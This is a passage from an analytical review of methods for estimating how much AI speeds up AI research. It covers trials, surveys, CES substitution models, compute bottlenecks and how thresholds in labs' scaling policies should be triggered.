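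It would also be expensive. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI costs $3,000 to observe without AI and $300 with it. A trial with 120 such tasks in each condition would cost nearly $400,000 in pay alone. METR expects that trials may become more expensive over time because the extra effort of working without AI grows as the tools improve.

### Fixed tasks

In a fixed-task experiment, the researchers choose the work, so participants cannot withhold the tasks that suit AI. The researchers can also include as many tasks of a rare type as they need. However, they can't easily study how people work on familiar code, because a task set by an outsider is usually new to everyone who attempts it. People who dislike working without AI may still refuse to take part.

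METR's November 2026 research note, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, describes a pilot that avoids such refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x (8 / 4.4).

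This design also deals with several of the distortions in the late-2025 trial. The script's running time measures quality in the same way for everyone, and a participant who stops improving the script still has a result to count. But 1.8x is the gain from one model over another. Measuring the gain over no AI would require comparing Opus 4.6 with unaided work on the same task. A single task also can't show how the speedup varies between tasks, and making a script faster probably suits AI better than most research does, because every attempt produces a clear score. With enough participants, the same design could compare novices and experts.

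The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating how long each task would take by hand instead of having a group work without AI. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take a person 80 hours. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that take an average of one hour with AI would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. This would make it affordable to include high-gain tasks, but any error in the estimated time causes a proportional error in the speedup. If the interpreter takes 40 hours by hand, the reported speedup is twice the true one, and recruiting more participants would not reduce the error. If people overestimate the time for some types of task more than for others, the comparison between types is wrong too.

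Good tasks take work to write, so sharing them would help. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials and listed standardized task libraries among the emerging solutions. Researchers could combine the results for each type of task from several small trials that used the same library.

### Randomizing by programmer

Giving each programmer AI for the whole trial or not at all removes the reason to withhold particular tasks, but it has the drawbacks in statistical power and recruitment described in the first section. How it affects subgroup estimates depends on the subgroup.

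Comparisons between types of task lose little precision, because each programmer still does both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. With 16 programmers doing 16 tasks each, and chance errors as large as METR's, the smallest detectable ratio would be about 1.54 under either design. This calculation leaves out variation in how familiarity affects different people.

Comparisons by expertise lose much more precision. In the earlier example of eight novices and eight experts, randomizing tasks gave a smallest detectable ratio of 1.68. Suppose people's general speed relative to their forecasts also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. If METR randomized people, only four novices and four experts would have AI, and the smallest detectable ratio would rise to about 2.8. The people most likely to decline would also be those with the most tool experience.

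### Observational data and surveys

Observational studies can include people who would refuse to join a trial, because nobody has to give up AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times. They estimate that coding agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%, assuming that early adopters would otherwise have followed a similar path to late adopters and firms that never adopted.

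This dataset is large enough for many subgroup comparisons, but the assumption then has to hold within each subgroup. It might not if, for example, firms hired more junior staff when they introduced agents. Chen and Stratton also measure adoption by firm rather than by individual, so their estimate averages over heavy users and people who ignored the tools. A difference between two groups of workers could therefore reflect what share of each group used AI rather than how much it helped those who did.

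Company records can provide more detail on research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the inference and serving systems that run finished models. These success rates don't measure speedup. They also cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so here the low-gain work is likely to be missing. This selection can also change, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

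Outsiders often can't check such evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

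Surveys are cheaper and can reach people who would refuse to work without AI, but they miss people too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey responded. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined, possibly because they knew that programmers in the first trial had overestimated their speedup. A survey can therefore show a difference between groups that differ only in how cautiously they answer.

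## From uneven task effects to a speedup figure for AI research

A speedup figure for AI research has to combine AI's effects on coding, running experiments, interpreting results and everything else researchers do. If the list of work is fixed, the averaging formula in the first section is enough. It gives 1.21x for the invented 40-hour week, and only 1.29x if the scaffolding becomes instant. But researchers can change the list. If scaffolding takes much less time, they can build more of it or spend the saved hours on design. How much the research gains then depends on how useful the extra work is.

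### Complements and substitutes

Two kinds of work are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other. Ten extra training runs add little if nobody has time to interpret them. Two kinds of work are substitutes if one can stand in for the other, as when a researcher tries fifty settings automatically instead of thinking hard about which one to choose. Economists describe the range between these cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

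Y = [β × q1^ρ + (1 − β) × q2^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the value of the research, q1 and q2 are the amounts of the two kinds of work relative to their levels before AI, and β is the share of time that the first kind took before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily researchers switch between the two kinds. If one kind becomes 1% faster relative to the other, the ratio of the faster kind to the other rises by about σ%.

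If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most value, the total speedup is

U = [sum(w_i × s_i^(σ − 1))]^(1/(σ − 1))

where w_i is again the share of time that task class i took before AI and s_i is its speedup factor. The table applies this to the invented week, with scaffolding sped up by 4x, unfamiliar code by 2x, familiar core code slowed to 0.84x and design unchanged.

| σ | Value produced in 40 hours | Hours spent on scaffolding | Value if scaffolding were instant |
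|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.21x | 2.4 | 1.29x |
| 0.25 | 1.25x | 3.3 | 1.41x |
| 0.5 | 1.30x | 4.6 | 1.65x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 8.0 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.74x | 18.4 | No limit |

Setting σ to 0, 1 or 2 gives the harmonic, geometric or arithmetic mean from the first section. Anyone who uses one of these averages to describe a researcher's output is therefore assuming how easily tasks can replace each other, usually without saying so.

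When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. When σ is 1 or above, the model implies that unlimited scaffolding would produce unlimited research, which is absurd. A σ that describes moderate changes well may be badly wrong when one task takes almost no time.

### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used this model to estimate how much coding agents had raised Anthropic researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That figure is an average per contributor, so the typical contributor's increase could be different.

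Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research value. He also assumes at first that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. With σ at 1, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. Other values of σ barely change the answer:

| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
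|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so only a very large coding speedup could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup also frees many hours for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. Both explanations give a similar overall speedup. Kwa considers a coding speedup above 23x implausible, and so puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.5 or higher.

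An estimate from a trial would be much less certain, because a trial measures how much faster people code, not how much code they choose to write. An 8x coding speedup would imply an overall speedup of 2.2x to 4.5x as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. The narrow range in the table is also partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. With 20 times as much code, the same calculation would give 3.4x to 6.0x.

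AI probably speeds up some code much more than the rest. Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, treats the two as complements with a σ of 0.5, and assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is a third as large on the log scale. Suppose each type took half of coding time before AI. Producing eight times as many lines then requires speedups of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code. Many of the extra lines are low-stakes, so the code is worth only about 6.2 times as much, and output per researcher rises by 2.49x. For low-stakes shares of coding time between 30% and 90%, Kwa's estimates of the rise in output range from 2.33x to 2.66x.

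This calculation is slightly inconsistent. Kwa uses the low-stakes share as a share of time in one formula and as a weight on quantities in another, and the two uses agree only when the share is one half. Measuring each kind of code relative to its earlier amount changes the range to about 2.4x to 2.8x, so his conclusion still holds.

Verbose code matters more. Kwa could compare ten programmers from METR's early-2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added more lines when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. Kwa divides the 8-fold increase in code by a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and gets an increase of about 4.4 times. The model with two kinds of code then gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

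Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times that level over the next two quarters. Newer models did not seem much wordier, so most of the later rise should be real. This argument about the trend is reasonable, though it rests partly on anecdote.

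The extra code may also be less useful. Kwa says people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for browsing long agent runs, or a complete second version of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The CES model allows for falling returns to extra code, but it assumes that people stop writing code when something else would be worth more, and they may keep going if writing code with agents is fun.

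Kwa's best estimate is that coding agents alone multiply output per researcher by about 2.5. He presents this as his own opinion, notes that others at METR disagree, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His colleague Nate Rush accepts that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. In the simplest version of the model, that would be a gain of about 1.6x.

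The estimate would fall further if the speedup were more uneven. AI might speed up low-stakes coding by more than 20x and do nothing for high-stakes coding or other work. If low-stakes coding took a quarter of coding time, and therefore an eighth of the week, making it instant would speed up a fixed list of work by only 1.14x. Even with Kwa's assumptions about shifting time, the gain could not exceed about 1.3x.

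Kwa finds this case implausible for two reasons. People now write very little code by hand, so they must be getting some speedup from AI on most of it. And people in METR's survey reported gains of around 2x, while many programmers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could no longer measure its effect properly. Neither reason is conclusive, because the programmers in METR's first trial also chose to use AI, and it slowed them down. The tools are much better now, so some speedup on high-stakes code is likely, but we can't infer its size from how widely people use AI.

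### Faster work and more valuable work

Kwa estimates the value of research, while most trials measure time. The difference shows up in METR's survey from February to April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. One of these questions asked how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

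An example from METR shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose somebody spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long without it, and AI has no effect on the other 36 hours. Their speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. But if the website is worth no more than 4 hours of their ordinary work, the value of their week hasn't increased. METR's randomized trials tend to leave out such projects, while a survey about speed includes the full time they would have taken without AI.

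Larger gains in value were common among startup employees, Claude Code or Codex users, and the heavier and more experienced AI users mentioned earlier. These groups probably overlap. The low figures from METR's own staff may reflect both caution and differences between their work and that of other respondents.

There are stronger reasons to distrust the size of the answers. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answers, but the results differed noticeably. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could find public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Looking back, respondents also estimated that their gain in March 2025 was about 1.3x. The programmers in METR's first trial held similar beliefs at that time, but AI was slowing them down.

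METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, because they may be more detached than the employees. It also says it does not know how to convert individual answers into an estimate of how much faster AI progress is going.

### From written code to released software

An increase in work can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

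| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) functions, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which makes code and the later human effort strong complements. If the two count equally at one stage and the human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code would multiply that stage's output by only 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26.

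Kwa's σ of at least 0.5 doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues, because the two values describe different things. Kwa compares code with everything else one researcher does, and lets that researcher move time freely between them. In his model, a σ of 0.25 would mean that researchers could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of their time. Demirer and colleagues hold later effort fixed as a simplification. Letting researchers move time freely would raise the limit from 1.26x to 2.52x, even with σ still at 0.25. A real research group is somewhere in between, since a researcher can use hours saved on coding to analyse results, but can't give them to a senior colleague whose approval everyone is waiting for.

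The table also gives reason to be cautious about line counts, since lines per pull request on GitHub rose nearly sevenfold. Anthropic's count may be less inflated because it covers merged code, which has at least passed whatever checks the company applies. Still, Kwa's largest uncertainty is whether a line of code represents as much output as it used to, and these data suggest that it often doesn't.

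Releases are an imperfect measure of value because a release can contain more features than before, and the data leave out software that companies use internally. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although the study's placebo tests with ordinary programming tools support its method. Demirer and colleagues also looked for signs of value in four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

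AI research has a similar chain, in which code leads to experiments, experiments lead to results that colleagues trust, and those results lead to changes in how a company trains its next model. Nobody seems to have published measurements at each stage. The losses could be smaller than in public software because a small team can act on a result the same day, or they could be larger because experiments also need computing power.

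### From one researcher to a company's progress

Computing power, or compute, is the reason that doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of research. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Researcher uplift here is the factor by which AI effectively speeds up all of researchers' work. Leaving out growth in compute, researcher uplift of 2x gives an R&D speedup of 1.46x, Kwa's first estimate of 2.83x gives 1.77x, and an R&D speedup of 2x requires researcher uplift of about 3.5x. The exponents behind these figures are a judgement, but as long as experiments take compute, it is hard to dispute that the R&D speedup is smaller than the researcher uplift.

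This helps explain a statement from Anthropic that looks inconsistent with Kwa's estimate. In the April 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and described the gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Researchers could have been producing more than twice as much while the company's progress sped up by much less.

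Anthropic's own threshold concerns that overall pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position on it changed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely. The policy notes that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

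In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

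METR's wider assessment, published on the same day in November, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall range, allowing for other uncertainties, was 1.3x to 3x, and that its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would make AI's contribution about 1.7x. In Greenblatt's formula, 1.7x corresponds to researcher uplift of about 2.6x, close to Kwa's central estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak support because the two figures describe different months and METR had to leave out most of the evidence behind its conclusions.

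Self-reports suggest a far larger speedup. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true of all the company's research work, the formula would give an R&D speedup of 3.9x. Part of the gap may be due to delay, since benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. The rest probably comes from employees counting speed as value and overestimating their gains, and from only some of the company's employees using that model.

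On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it described this assessment as uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the filing does not say which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

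### What a trigger should measure

A warning level can trigger too early, which would lead a company to adopt expensive security and monitoring before it needed them, or fail to trigger in time, which would leave those measures unfinished when research had already sped up. The choice of what to measure affects both risks, and it matters more when AI's effects are more uneven.

The table compares three simple rules for a 2x trigger in a trial the size of METR's first one, with five types of task that took equal time before AI. Each percentage is the chance that the rule would set off the alarm. The average here comes from a regression on log times. The second column shows how much faster a fixed list of work would be finished, and an alarm is false if that figure is below 2x.

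| True speedups | Fixed list of work | Average reaches 2x | Slowest type reaches 2x | Any type reaches 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five types at 1.5x | 1.5x | Under 1% | Under 1% | 23% |
| One type at 10x, four at 1.2x | 1.46x | 14% | Under 1% | Nearly 100% |
| All five types at 2x | 2x | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Four types at 4x, one at 1x | 2.5x | Nearly 100% | Under 1% | Nearly 100% |

The average is statistically the most reliable of the three because it uses all the data. Its main weakness is that some ways of calculating it exaggerate the speedup. With one type at 10x and four at 1.2x, the arithmetic mean of the speedup factors is 2.96x, so a trigger based on it would go off even though the work takes only 31% less time. A trigger based on self-reported speed would have the same fault.

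A company that relies on an average can also get its warning too late. Suppose AI makes scaffolding and unfamiliar code instant in the invented week. The total speedup is still only 1.48x, because familiar core code and design take as long as before. If AI's effect on core code then improves from 0.84x to 1.33x, the total reaches 2x. One moderate improvement, perhaps from a single new model, would bring a company that seemed well below the threshold up to it.

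If types of task are complements, an alarm could depend on the speedup of the slowest essential type. When design and interpretation hold everything else back, speeding them up would speed up the whole. Such a rule rarely gives a false alarm about researchers' speed, though it could still give one about overall progress if compute holds research back. But it can miss large speedups. If AI did everything except design instantly, the invented week would take 8 hours instead of 40, a 5x speedup, and the rule would not raise an alarm. Noise makes misses more likely, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the true speedup were 2x for all five types, the slowest would appear to be at about 1.6x on average.

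Someone also has to decide which tasks are essential and measure AI's effect on them. Judgement is the obvious candidate for an essential task, given Anthropic's April remark and the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the engineering succeeded but the conclusions were rejected. However, nobody has measured how much AI speeds up this type of work.

A published profile would list the speedup for each type of task, the interval around it, and the task's share of researchers' time. Readers could see whether a gain came from scaffolding or from design, and calculate the total with whatever σ they found plausible. In the invented week, the total would be between 1.21x and 1.41x for any σ from 0 to 1. The profile would still need a rule for when to act. Calculating the total for a range of σ and acting when it reaches 2x for a plausible part of that range would cause fewer false alarms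 than acting when any type of task exceeds 2x, which the table shows is a poor rule.

A profile can miss gains too. Trials leave out tasks that people refuse to do without AI, and Chan and colleagues point out that surveys can miss tasks that AI has taken over so completely that researchers no longer think of them as part of their job. A company could also choose its categories so that no single one looked alarming. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish measures of productivity and of how much their agents do, but have not proposed values that would trigger limits on research. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. One feared that a more concrete limit would have less to do with the real danger.

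Chan and colleagues propose a measurement that would provide much of the information a profile needs. Software, possibly using AI, would classify what is on researchers' screens and record how they divide their time. The categories would include writing code, designing experiments, monitoring runs, analysing results, attending meetings, directing AI tools and reviewing their output. A company would report the mean and median share for each category over time. A large shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

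These shares would give the weights for the averaging formula and could also narrow down σ. In Kwa's model, researchers who now spend 17% of their time coding would have a σ of about 0.5, while those who still spend half their time on it would have a σ of 1. The time spent reviewing AI's output could show whether review was becoming a bottleneck. Speedup factors would have to come from other sources, such as trials or the surveys by task category that Chan and colleagues also suggest.

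Time records would not capture thinking done on the way home, and the shares of time spent on different tasks could change because the company's priorities had changed. Employees may also object to software that monitors their screens. But the records don't require anyone to work without AI or to guess how long a task would have taken by hand, the two requirements that have made recent speedup estimates so hard to trust.
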